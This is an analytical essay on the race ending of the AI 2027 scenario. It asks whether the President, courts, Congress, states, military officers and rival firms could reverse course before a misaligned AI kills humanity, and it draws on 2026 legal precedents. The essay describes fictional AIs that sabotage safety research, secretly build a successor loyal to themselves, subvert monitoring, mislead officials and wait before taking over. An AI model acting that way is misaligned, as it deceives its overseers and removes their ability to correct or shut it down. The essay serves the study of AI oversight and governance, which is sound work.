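# Whether institutions would reverse course before the catastrophe in AI 2027's race ending

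## What happens in the race ending and when control is lost

*AI 2027* is a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. The story begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027 it splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in charge. In the other, the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its safety researchers suspect of working against them, and in mid-2030 an AI kills almost everyone.

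AI 2027 dates the loss of human control to the end of 2027, about two and a half years before the killing. An obvious objection is that courts, armed forces, rival firms, allied states or plain bureaucratic delay would prevent the killing in that time. Whether they could depends on exactly what humans have lost by the end of 2027, which the story describes fairly specifically.

### How the authors built the story

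AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing with what would happen next until the story reached an ending. The draft was then scrapped and restarted many times. AI 2027 says it wasn't written to reach any particular ending. The race ending was written first and was considered the most plausible. The slowdown branch was added afterwards to also depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. AI 2027 doesn't recommend either branch as a plan.

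AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, 8 to 14 players spend four hours acting out the development of advanced AI in the group's exercise. They start from the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy, because the group regards that month as the last one that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves. In some runs, governments cede power to the leading company without much thought. Taiwan sometimes gets invaded, and a few runs escalate to a world war. Such an exercise is decent evidence about which moves informed people think of under pressure, but weaker evidence about what a real cabinet or general staff would do. The quiet surrender in the race ending is one of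 several outcomes the runs produce.

AI 2027 describes its scenario as "one of many possible futures". Its authors say their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and that the climb from an AI research engineer to superintelligence over the course of 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level general AI, with medians somewhat later. They also track when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. These changes in dates matter little to whether institutions would reverse course,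 which depends more on the intervals between events than on the year.

Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the large matters, including misalignment and government involvement. It filled in the smaller details knowing that each was improbable. Showing that a particular vote or treaty is unlikely is therefore a weak criticism of the scenario, while showing that the US government would behave quite differently in general would challenge something the team meant.

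### The race ending as institutions meet it

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), institutions react early. In February 2027 OpenBrain presents its new model, Agent-2, to the government, and someone raises the possibility of nationalising the company. The President settles for extra security requirements in OpenBrain's defence contract, which come too late to stop China from stealing the model. In July the trailing American AI companies push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because OpenBrain already has enough support from the President.

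In August the White House realizes that AIs now do most of the work of AI research. Officials draw up plans to hand rival companies' datacentres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, and ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres. A much smaller group plans for an AI that goes rogue, and worries mainly that it would escape and ally with a foreign adversary. Nobody is sure how to plan for that, but government and company officials agree on an emergency shutdown system for any datacentre where something suspicious turns up. Chinese overtures about arms control produce no agreement.

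In September, OpenBrain develops Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. It runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Researchers notice that it does better on some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been sabotaging the work. The safety team wants to shelve it. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

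In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the safety team. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits demanding a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join the demand. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. It then amends the company's contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company, whereas in the slowdown branch it votes 6 to 4 against doing so. OpenBrain applies quick fixes, and the warning signs go away.

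In November Agent-4 finishes Agent-5, a successor it has secretly designed to serve Agent-4's goals. China is now three months behind, and its leader is frightened by Chinese researchers' case that the AIs may be misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most of the American public favours talks. OpenBrain's leadership argues to the President that the US should not stop while it is winning, and he agrees.

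By December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly, and nearly all who have access do so for hours a day. Some refuse, and lose ground to rivals who don't. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the matching case in Beijing. The generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed Agent-5 into the armed forces. Both governments waive regulations in special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories, and by the end of the year the zones turn out a million robots a month. (The presidential election due that November never comes up, which is odd in a story so interested in Washington.)

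In 2029 the two powers make peace. Their AIs propose the central term of the deal, a joint successor called Consensus-1 that will supposedly want both nations to flourish. Under international monitoring, each side replaces the chips that ran its old AI. Consensus-1 is in fact a compromise between the two AIs, both of which are misaligned. In early 2030 it gets permission to expand into land where people live. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the survivors.

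Humans approve much of this sequence. After October 2027, officials and executives grant Agent-5 autonomy, admit it to the armed forces, waive the rules for its factories and ratify its treaty. As late as mid-2028, it still needs permission for high-level decisions, and the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Nobody in the race ending abolishes Congress or disbands the Pentagon. These institutions are captured, in the sense that they keep their formal powers but use them as the AI advises.

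### Three questions about control

AI 2027 dates the loss of control to December 2027, which it calls "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. Earlier in the same chapter, it explains why Agent-5 doesn't simply launch a coup. Agent-5 plausibly could, but that would be risky because "the humans could still likely 'pull the plug' if they tried to".

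Side by side the two statements look inconsistent. If people can pull the plug in December, why is January too late? The answer is that "control" covers several abilities which needn't disappear together. Three questions separate them:

- Could humans switch the AI off?
- Would they decide to?
- If the AI resisted, could they win by force?

In December 2027, humans can likely still switch off Agent-5. OpenBrain's people own the datacentres, and the emergency system has been in place since August. Kokotajlo and colleagues specify in a footnote to the November section that Agent-5 hasn't compromised the datacentre, because showing its overseers fake code would carry too high a risk of detection. Humans can still read all of the code, though they can't understand it. By mid-2028, Agent-5 has complete control of OpenBrain's computing hardware and has wholly subverted the monitoring. AI 2027 doesn't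 say when shutting it down stops being possible. It could be early 2028 or the hardware swap of 2029, which makes a large difference to how long institutions have to reverse course.

Humans keep the option of using force for longer. AI 2027 explains in another footnote that Agent-5 prizes reliability over speed because humans still have greater physical capabilities, including nuclear weapons, and might use them to stop it permanently or set it back for a long time. That lead shrinks through 2028 as robot factories multiply and Agent-5 moves into the military. It does not become common knowledge until late 2029 that the AIs would overpower humanity in a fight.

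In AI 2027's race ending, humans lose the will to switch the AI off while they probably still could, and roughly two years before they would certainly lose a war against it. By the end of 2027, the officials who could order a shutdown regard Agent-5 as the best employee they have ever had, and the few people warning about it have only circumstantial evidence and a record of predicting disasters that didn't happen.

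Asked on the podcast why a superintelligence would wait until 2030, Lifland said that its biggest risk in waiting is perhaps that humans somehow decide to take back control, but that the AI would know this risk to be extremely low. It would use the delay to build a self-sufficient base of factories, power plants and robots, so that it no longer needs people. He conceded that it is "a bit of a weird combination" for the AI to be very sure that humans won't change their minds but not yet sure that it could survive without them. He also said the team hadn't thought that much about the exact timing.

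The combination is odd but coherent, and it means that the forecast loss of control at the end of 2027 depends largely on human decisions. The critics' best objection is therefore that a frightened president or a new one might decide differently, which would not help if humans were physically locked out.

The window for reversing course is also shorter than two and a half years. Someone has to actually withdraw the AI's access, powers or computing hardware, and the means of doing so weaken throughout 2028. A government that decided to do this in the spring of 2028 might still be able to. After the treaty, it would have to rely on hardware the AIs had designed and on armed forces that already depended on them. The usable window therefore runs from the end of 2027 to a date in 2028 or 2029 that the scenario doesn't specify.

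Humans would still have lost control at the end of 2027 if Consensus-1 had spared everyone. Lifland thinks there is a less than 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, partly because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. He says many of AI 2027's authors were close to 50% when they wrote it.

### A point of no return before any visible disaster

The point of no return is the time after which humans can no longer realistically regain control, even if the harm comes much later. In an AXRP interview, Lifland placed it in "late 2027 or end of 2027". Before the scenario was written, Kokotajlo (2020) defined it in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* as "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk". He added that it would probably be an extended period in which people gradually lose influence over the future, rather than a literal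 day.

In 2020, Kokotajlo criticized the practice of measuring AI's arrival by economic growth. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for instance, had defined transformative AI as software that speeds up the growth of the world economy tenfold. Kokotajlo worried that growth might not reflect the change until it was too late. Growth accelerates once AI has certain capabilities and people have had time to deploy them. A point of no return also comes some time after AI gains certain capabilities, but the capabilities and the delay may be different. He argued that anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to show that both the capabilities and the delays are closely related.

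He gave reasons to think politics could move faster than the economy. Automating most jobs requires AIs that are cheaper than workers, plus years of designing products and building factories. A single very clever AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. A misaligned AI wins if it can neutralise its opposition, even if it rules nobody at first, because delay then works in its favour. In 2020 he described that opposition as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" with blogs. The AI would only have to convince the people in power that the safety method used on it had worked, and plenty of high-status humans would already be saying so. The Oversight Committee storyline in the race ending largely follows this passage.

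Kokotajlo pointed to European empires as a precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still appeared to be following its ancient trend, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. This supports the narrow claim that power can shift before the growth statistics do. It is less helpful on the question of the off-switch, because the Aztecs had no comparable way to stop the Spanish. Kokotajlo also allowed that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. He later reported that Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher, still expected growth to come first, and he took Christiano's objection to the historical precedent seriously.

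The race ending only partly fits the 2020 argument. GDP is already ballooning in December 2027, so the economy does give a signal, though most of the industrial build-up comes in the next two years. But the signal looks like good news. Politics is also friendlier that winter and the new apps are excellent, so an institution waiting for visible harm before it acts would see a boom instead.

Under the 2020 definition, the point of no return could even come slightly earlier than the authors' date, the end of December. If "we" in that definition means the people trying to reduce the risk, they lose most of their influence when the committee votes in October. The worried members of the safety team have then lost the argument, and although they keep looking for ways to expose Agent-4, they have little left except hope. If "we" means anyone with the authority to order a shutdown, the end of December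 is the better date, and critics have to dispute that one. Institutions do act in the race ending, in August and again in October 2027, so critics must show that they would act again later and that the later action would work.

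## The objection that governments, courts and armed forces would step in

In January 2028 the US government still has all of its legal powers, and officials can probably still switch Agent-5 off. Critics of the race ending don't need everyone in Washington to become alarmed at once, because each permission Agent-5 needs over the next two years must pass at least one veto point, a person or body that can block it by refusing. They can refuse without proof that the AI is misaligned. If the 2029 deal with China went to the Senate as a formal treaty, 34 uneasy senators could block it, although presidents often avoid the Senate by signing executive agreements.

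Two published critics have argued for parts of this objection. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the impulses of the people. Ball puts the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, but he thinks stories of an overnight takeover ignore the decades it takes to replace equipment and build infrastructure. He also worries that the American military is adopting AI too slowly. He wasn't answering the race ending, where the takeover lasts more than two years and involves a great deal of building, but his points suggest that a state would have time to react once enough people were angry. The blogger SE Gyges has argued that mass unemployment would make people very angry.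 Neither critic examines the legal powers that officials would use.

### The President

Of those who could step in, the President can act fastest and needs the least information. The government and OpenBrain have had an agreed emergency shutdown system for datacentres since August 2027, so the President could start a halt with a phone call. If OpenBrain's leaders refused, the President could cancel the company's defence contract, withdraw its employees' security clearances or send people to occupy the buildings.

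Harry Truman did something similar in April 1952, when he seized most of the country's steel mills overnight to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, and he gave the mills back. A president who seized datacentres on equally doubtful authority might also lose in court. But Agent-5 could be off for some or all of the weeks before the ruling, which would give investigators time to work.

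The statutes a president might use to shut down an AI don't clearly fit that purpose. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, the President can make companies put government orders first and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Congress wrote the act to get things produced, and officials in the race ending plan to use it that way, to give OpenBrain more computing power. Using it to idle a datacentre would be new. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers threats that come at least substantially from abroad, so it would suit a Chinese AI better than an American one. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the President can close wire-communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war, but it isn't clear that a datacentre counts as such a facility.

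None of these powers requires a finding that an AI is misaligned. The President only has to think that stopping is worth the drawbacks. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the President in the race ending worries as early as August 2027 that the AIs may be flattering him the way people do before they betray him. He asks whether it is safe to connect them to military command networks, and OpenBrain reassures him. A critic can reasonably say that he might ask again the following February.

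In 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read AI 2027, whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance said, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. Gyges took the answer as a sign that the scenario had failed to make officials take a pause seriously. Another reader was encouraged that Vance hadn't dismissed the idea. Both readings are fair, but Vance's doubt was about China, not legal authority. In the scenario, the same worry decides the Oversight Committee's vote in October 2027.

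### Courts

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day and, in an emergency, before hearing the other side. The applicant must swear to facts showing immediate and irreparable injury. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for good cause. A preliminary injunction can then keep things as they are until trial. To get one, plaintiffs must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour them. A judge could use either order to stop OpenBrain from running Agent-5 or, more modestly, to stop the government from giving it new powers.

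A plaintiff with a good claim would be hard to find. No law in the story forbids a company from using an AI that its own researchers distrust, so the plaintiff would have to sue over something else, such as a breached permit or retaliation against a whistleblower. A judge who finds retaliation can reinstate the whistleblower but is unlikely to close a datacentre over it.

Plaintiffs suing over a future injury must also show that it is "certainly impending". The Supreme Court used that phrase in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) when it threw out a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was watching them. The evidence against Agent-4 is similarly out of reach, inside a project whose staff need security clearances. It is also unreliable, partly because some of it comes from probes of the AI's internal activity, which go off when Agent-4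 seems to be thinking about deception or takeover but also give false alarms.

Judges are especially wary of overruling the military. The modern test for preliminary injunctions comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups seeking to protect whales had won limits on the Navy's sonar training. The Supreme Court struck down the limits the Navy had appealed, giving great weight to officers' views about the training they needed. Government lawyers defending Agent-5 would cite the case prominently.

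Courts are much more useful to an executive that wants something stopped. In March 1979 the government sued to keep the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked publication within days, despite American law's strong presumption against censoring the press in advance. If the President wanted Agent-5 shut down and OpenBrain resisted, a court would probably issue a restraining order quickly.

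### Congress and the states

Congress already issues subpoenas in October 2027. Members of the safety team who want to talk could testify within days, and the public would learn a lot. But a subpoena only produces information, and an administration that doesn't want to provide it can delay for a long time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and questioned him in June 2021. The same delay from October 2027 would last until December 2029, when Consensus-1 is already running.

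Congress can also withhold money. In 1973 it cut off funds for the American bombing of Cambodia from 15 August, and the bombing ended. A ban on spending money to put AI in command of weapons would target what the Pentagon does in 2028. It would affect OpenBrain's datacentres much less, since private investors can pay for those. The President could veto the ban, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, so its backers would probably attach it to a budget he needed. This might take weeks or months. Legislators wouldn't have to agree about misalignment to support the ban, and in the race ending many of them already want to stop AI because of job losses or its dangerous capabilities.

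A robot economy would need land, electricity and pollution permits. State and local governments decide how people may use most private land, and states regulate much of the electricity supply and issue many of the permits. States would struggle to close a datacentre that was already running, but they can delay a new one for months or years over noise or electricity bills. In 2028 the special economic zones would need the states' cooperation, unless Congress overrode state law or the federal government built on its own land.

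Events in spring 2026 give little reason to rely on the states to step in. According to *Government control of AI has begun*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the country's first datacentre moratorium. The speaker of the Florida House blocked an AI bill that the governor, a member of his own party, wanted. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's AI law, and the White House was reportedly working to kill AI bills in several Republican states. Even if a dozen states resisted, it might not matter much, because Agent-5 only needs enough willing states to host its factories. Resistance would work better if it affected a bottleneck, such as a state with a large share of the existing datacentres.

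### Officers

American officers must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones. An order to give an AI more authority isn't plainly unlawful. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous weapons, but the department's leaders can rewrite that directive.

Military officers would probably resist in quieter ways than refusing orders. They can insist on more testing, tell a congressional committee what they really think, or resign. The President can replace a reluctant general in a day but can't easily replace a large part of the officer corps, so officers in effect have a veto if enough of them share the same objection.

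In the race ending, military officers share a concern about taking humans out of the loop, but they drop it after Agent-5 warns about Chinese weapons. To hold out, they would need a way to check those warnings without Agent-5, such as human agents in China or analysts working from raw satellite pictures. Nothing in the story rules this out. But China really is rearming, so an officer who suspected Agent-5 would also have to doubt intelligence that describes a real buildup.

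### What might prompt them to act

In an August 2025 critique, Gyges argued that AI 2027 doesn't work through the consequences of replacing most white-collar work. If those jobs vanished overnight, Gyges wrote, "The world would end." Gyges meant that society would immediately change as profoundly as it did with the invention of writing or agriculture, and that nobody could predict what came next. AI 2027 instead offers a few paragraphs about apps, start-ups and AI friends. In the slowdown branch, Congress responds with some payments like those made during the COVID pandemic.

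One reply, which did not persuade Gyges, was that widespread disorder would not have time to develop, and that the government could head off protests by nationalising OpenBrain and paying everyone a basic income. Only four months pass between July 2027, when OpenBrain releases a cheap AI that can do most remote work, and November, by which time the government has decided whether to trust Agent-4.

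Gyges overstates what happens in July. Companies have almost stopped hiring programmers, and start-ups are promising to disrupt nearly every profession, but the story doesn't describe mass layoffs that month. The big losses come in 2028, after OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. The four-month reply doesn't cover that period, when institutions would also have their last chance to reverse course. For 2028, Kokotajlo and colleagues answer instead that Agent-5 manages the transition so skilfully, and tax revenue grows so fast, that people are happy to be replaced.

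That is a lot to happen in a few months, even with a superintelligence running the programme. The pandemic provides evidence for both sides. American employers shed about 20 million jobs in April 2020, and Congress had passed a relief package of roughly $2 trillion the month before. A frightened Congress can evidently act within weeks, but it responded first by sending money. Gyges's argument makes the calm of 2028 hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the state would turn the AI off. A government that withdrew Agent-5 to save office jobs would still have reversed course, even if misalignment played no part in the decision.

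A presidential election also falls in the middle of the story, on 7 November 2028. The race ending's main text never mentions it, although the Vice President runs and wins in the slowdown branch. A new president would take office on 20 January 2029, possibly before the two powers replace their AI hardware under the treaty. The new president could dismiss the cabinet, cancel OpenBrain's contract and reject the treaty without admitting a mistake of their own. No one in the federal government can easily postpone the handover, because the Constitution ends the old president's term at noon that day.

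Candidates would have reason to campaign against AI well before then. In July 2027 only 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove. By October many opposition legislators call stopping AI their top priority, and the first primaries are a few months away. An unpopular president might pause Agent-5 in the spring of 2028 to keep the opposition from campaigning on the issue. A pause then would be more useful than one under a new president in 2029, because the off-switch is more likely to work at the earlier date.

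By the autumn, voters would have seen months of extraordinary growth. A candidate hostile to AI would be promising to end it, while running against an opponent with a superintelligent campaign adviser. A winner who meant to keep that promise would inherit armed forces that Agent-5 had already entered. An election guarantees a fresh decision, which no other institution does. But that decision can be different only if at least one serious candidate stays hostile to AI through the boom, and AI 2027 needed to explain why none does.

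### The Anthropic lawsuits

In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, one of the world's leading AIs, and two courts reviewed the order. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

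The Pentagon went from giving Anthropic an ultimatum to ordering Claude's removal in ten days, according to dates that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes from the appeals court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump had meanwhile told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently.

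Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two places. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government in late March. The case under the other statute went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation of a model that the military had used in operations since 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI in wartime.

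The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims and held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it. "The record is slim," she wrote of the government's justification (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one, citing the need for "more deference" to the department when it assesses national security.

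The D.C. judges disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is. The statute covers someone who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was targeting bad actors who use deception. The majority held that a supplier can qualify because of what it does, whatever its motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association with an obvious interest in the matter, warns that officials can now use the law to coerce contractors over ordinary licence terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling hands the secretary "virtually unchecked power". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is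 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The judge in San Francisco issued the interim order about three and a half weeks after Hegseth's determination. An equally fast order after the Oversight Committee's vote in October 2027 would come in time to interfere with the building of Agent-5, or at least with its early use. The full rulings took nearly six and nearly seven months. Similar delays after the Committee's vote would put them in spring 2028, which may be too late, since Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing hardware by the middle of that year. The Pentagon's original 180 days also ran out on 2 September, three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

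The outcomes weaken the critics' objection more than the delays do. Anthropic was asking judges to restrain the executive, and so would anyone who sued to stop Agent-5 while the President supported it. In April the appeals panel weighed one company's financial harm against the needs of a military at war and refused to suspend the designation, and two of its three judges sided with the government again in September. With DeepCent two months behind, government lawyers would have a stronger national-security argument. Judge Lin did refuse to defer, but she was protecting a company from punishment for its speech. American courts have a long history of doing that, but they have no comparable line of cases about misaligned AI.

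The D.C. ruling would greatly help a secretary who had turned against Agent-5. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the judges at the May hearing suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough to act. On that view, the secretary could ban Agent-5 from military systems based on the safety team's circumstantial memo, without proving that the AI meant any harm.

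The ban would still only cover government supply chains. Anthropic kept its datacentres in 2026 and went on developing AI. By spring, as Transformer noted, the White House was reportedly preparing guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, despite the designation. Hegseth had acted because the company wanted to keep limits on autonomous weapons that he wanted removed. The episode is good evidence that the American state can coerce an AI company in under two weeks, but not that it would use this power to restrain an AI, because here it was trying to remove limits.

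### Other federal action in 2026

That same spring, the White House came closer to restraining an AI for its abilities when it asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Officials apparently feared that the wrong people would get to use the model's hacking skills. Transformer pointed out that the officials had no specific legal authority to block a release and no threshold for deciding when to block one. Anthropic could have refused, but that would have made its relationship with the government even worse. Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

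This supports one of the critics' points, that a president may not need a statute to make a leading developer hold back. But officials reportedly also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers and the government at once, and staff at the National Security Agency were testing Mythos themselves. The restriction kept the model from outsiders while the government went on using it. In the race ending, Agent-4 does the damage inside OpenBrain and doesn't need to be released, so a limit on customers would make no difference.

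Politicians of both parties have also considered government ownership of AI companies. In June 2026 Trump said he was considering government stakes in the largest ones, with the proceeds going to the public as dividends, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 50 per cent federal ownership. *Code Isn't a Coup*, an investor's essay that reports both plans, rejects the idea of an unstoppable AI but doesn't argue that institutions would stop it. A government that owned half of OpenBrain could order a shutdown, but doing so would end its own income from the company and its voters' dividends.

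Trump's statements about the danger from AI have varied. In September he called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a federal AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Early in November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

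A president this changeable could suddenly order a halt and lift it just as suddenly. The condition about China would be hard to meet in October 2027, when DeepCent is two months behind, and perhaps easier a month later, when China's leader is offering major concessions for a pause. The task force might give a worried official a quicker route to the President, but it doesn't by itself give anyone a new power to stop an AI.

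Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. In the race ending's timeline, Democratic committee chairs would be in place when the safety team's memo leaks. They could keep the team's members testifying in public for months, and could put conditions on the defence budget before the generals brought in Agent-5. This makes it harder to believe that the political fight dies down after the committee's vote. But without two-thirds of both houses, Democrats couldn't override a veto, and the current President would keep the power to order an immediate shutdown until January 2029.

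## The objection that rival firms and allied states would resist

Like officials in Washington, other AI companies and foreign governments could obstruct Agent-5, and they could do so even if the President trusted it completely. The companies have their own models and datacentres. The governments have armies and power grids, and a few host factories that OpenBrain depends on.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in July 2025 that such resistance could work. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) copied Buterin's essay onto the forum LessWrong and answered it passage by passage. Several other researchers joined the argument.

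### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin expects superintelligence later than 2027, but he sets aside its timing and whether it would be dangerous by default. He objects that in the race ending, Agent-5 and then Consensus-1 gain enormous economic and destructive power, while everyone else can produce and defend about as much as before. Yet an infographic accompanying the story includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and even mind uploading. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can equip buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

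He proposes countering the engineered diseases of mid-2030 with cleaner air, constant testing for unfamiliar viruses and ways of strengthening people's immune systems. He estimates that together these would cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20, enough to stop even measles.

Defences like these protect more than a few hobbyists only if Consensus-1 does not control all physical security forces, whether run by humans or AIs, and cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once. People must also still want to defend themselves, and Buterin suggests giving them AI advisers loyal to their users to help with this.

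He thinks the condition about security forces may or may not be met. Some countries have a single national police force and others have many local ones, and AI will probably make all of them rebuild. Governments could get lazy and depend on one supplier, such as the software company Palantir, or combine local and open-source technology.

Buterin is more confident about defending against hacking. Careful programmers already leave fewer bugs per thousand lines of code than they used to, and engineers are getting better at isolating the small part of a system that has to be secure. Once developers have highly capable AI bug-finders, they can run them before releasing software. Some bugs would survive, either because people find it hard to specify what they want or because nobody bothers to perfect unimportant software. Buterin doesn't think either reason applies to the code that keeps people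 alive. If a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write that code without serious holes, he argues, then superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027 describes.

Buterin admits that this is more optimistic than the usual view among security experts. He also grants that a superintelligent bug-finder would find a lot of bugs if the attacker alone had it. That exception applies to much of the race ending, where Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity from September 2027. Secure code is possible in principle, but the defenders need a trustworthy AI to check it before an untrustworthy one attacks.

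Buterin thinks even imperfect defences would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking, if they created a high chance of at least partial failure, because it would have a lot to lose. This fits the cautious Consensus-1 well. But a cautious AI could also respond to better defences by waiting longer while its factories multiplied. Even if Consensus-1 were deterred, it would still be running the world, and surviving behind good filters wouldn't give people back the ability to switch it off. Buterin's argument is therefore a much better objection to the killing in 2030 than to the loss of control in 2027.

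Kokotajlo conceded part of this objection. He said that real events would probably be messier than the story, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike, and that he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He still thought humanity's position would be grim once both the company and the US government trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected that in this story every defensive technology comes from AI, and the best AIs are all on the same side. Those AIs could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or invent a poor version. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thought people might notice this. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences, have human experts list their own 50, and be suspicious if the AI had missed a great idea.

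Kokotajlo replied with an analogy. He said plenty of people don't want OpenAI to accumulate unaccountable power, but if experts listed the ten best reforms to prevent it, OpenAI would quite plausibly be doing none of them, and no consensus would form that this proved bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, who has written about making deals with AIs, answered that OpenAI would respond if the US government and most of civil society pressed it, and that OpenBrain's staff have that kind of power over their AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff distrusted Agent-5, but he had been picturing one whose leaders trusted it while a few junior employees worried. In that case, a rival company is useful because its leaders can order the filters and bug-finders without first convincing OpenBrain's leaders.

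### Rival AIs as witnesses

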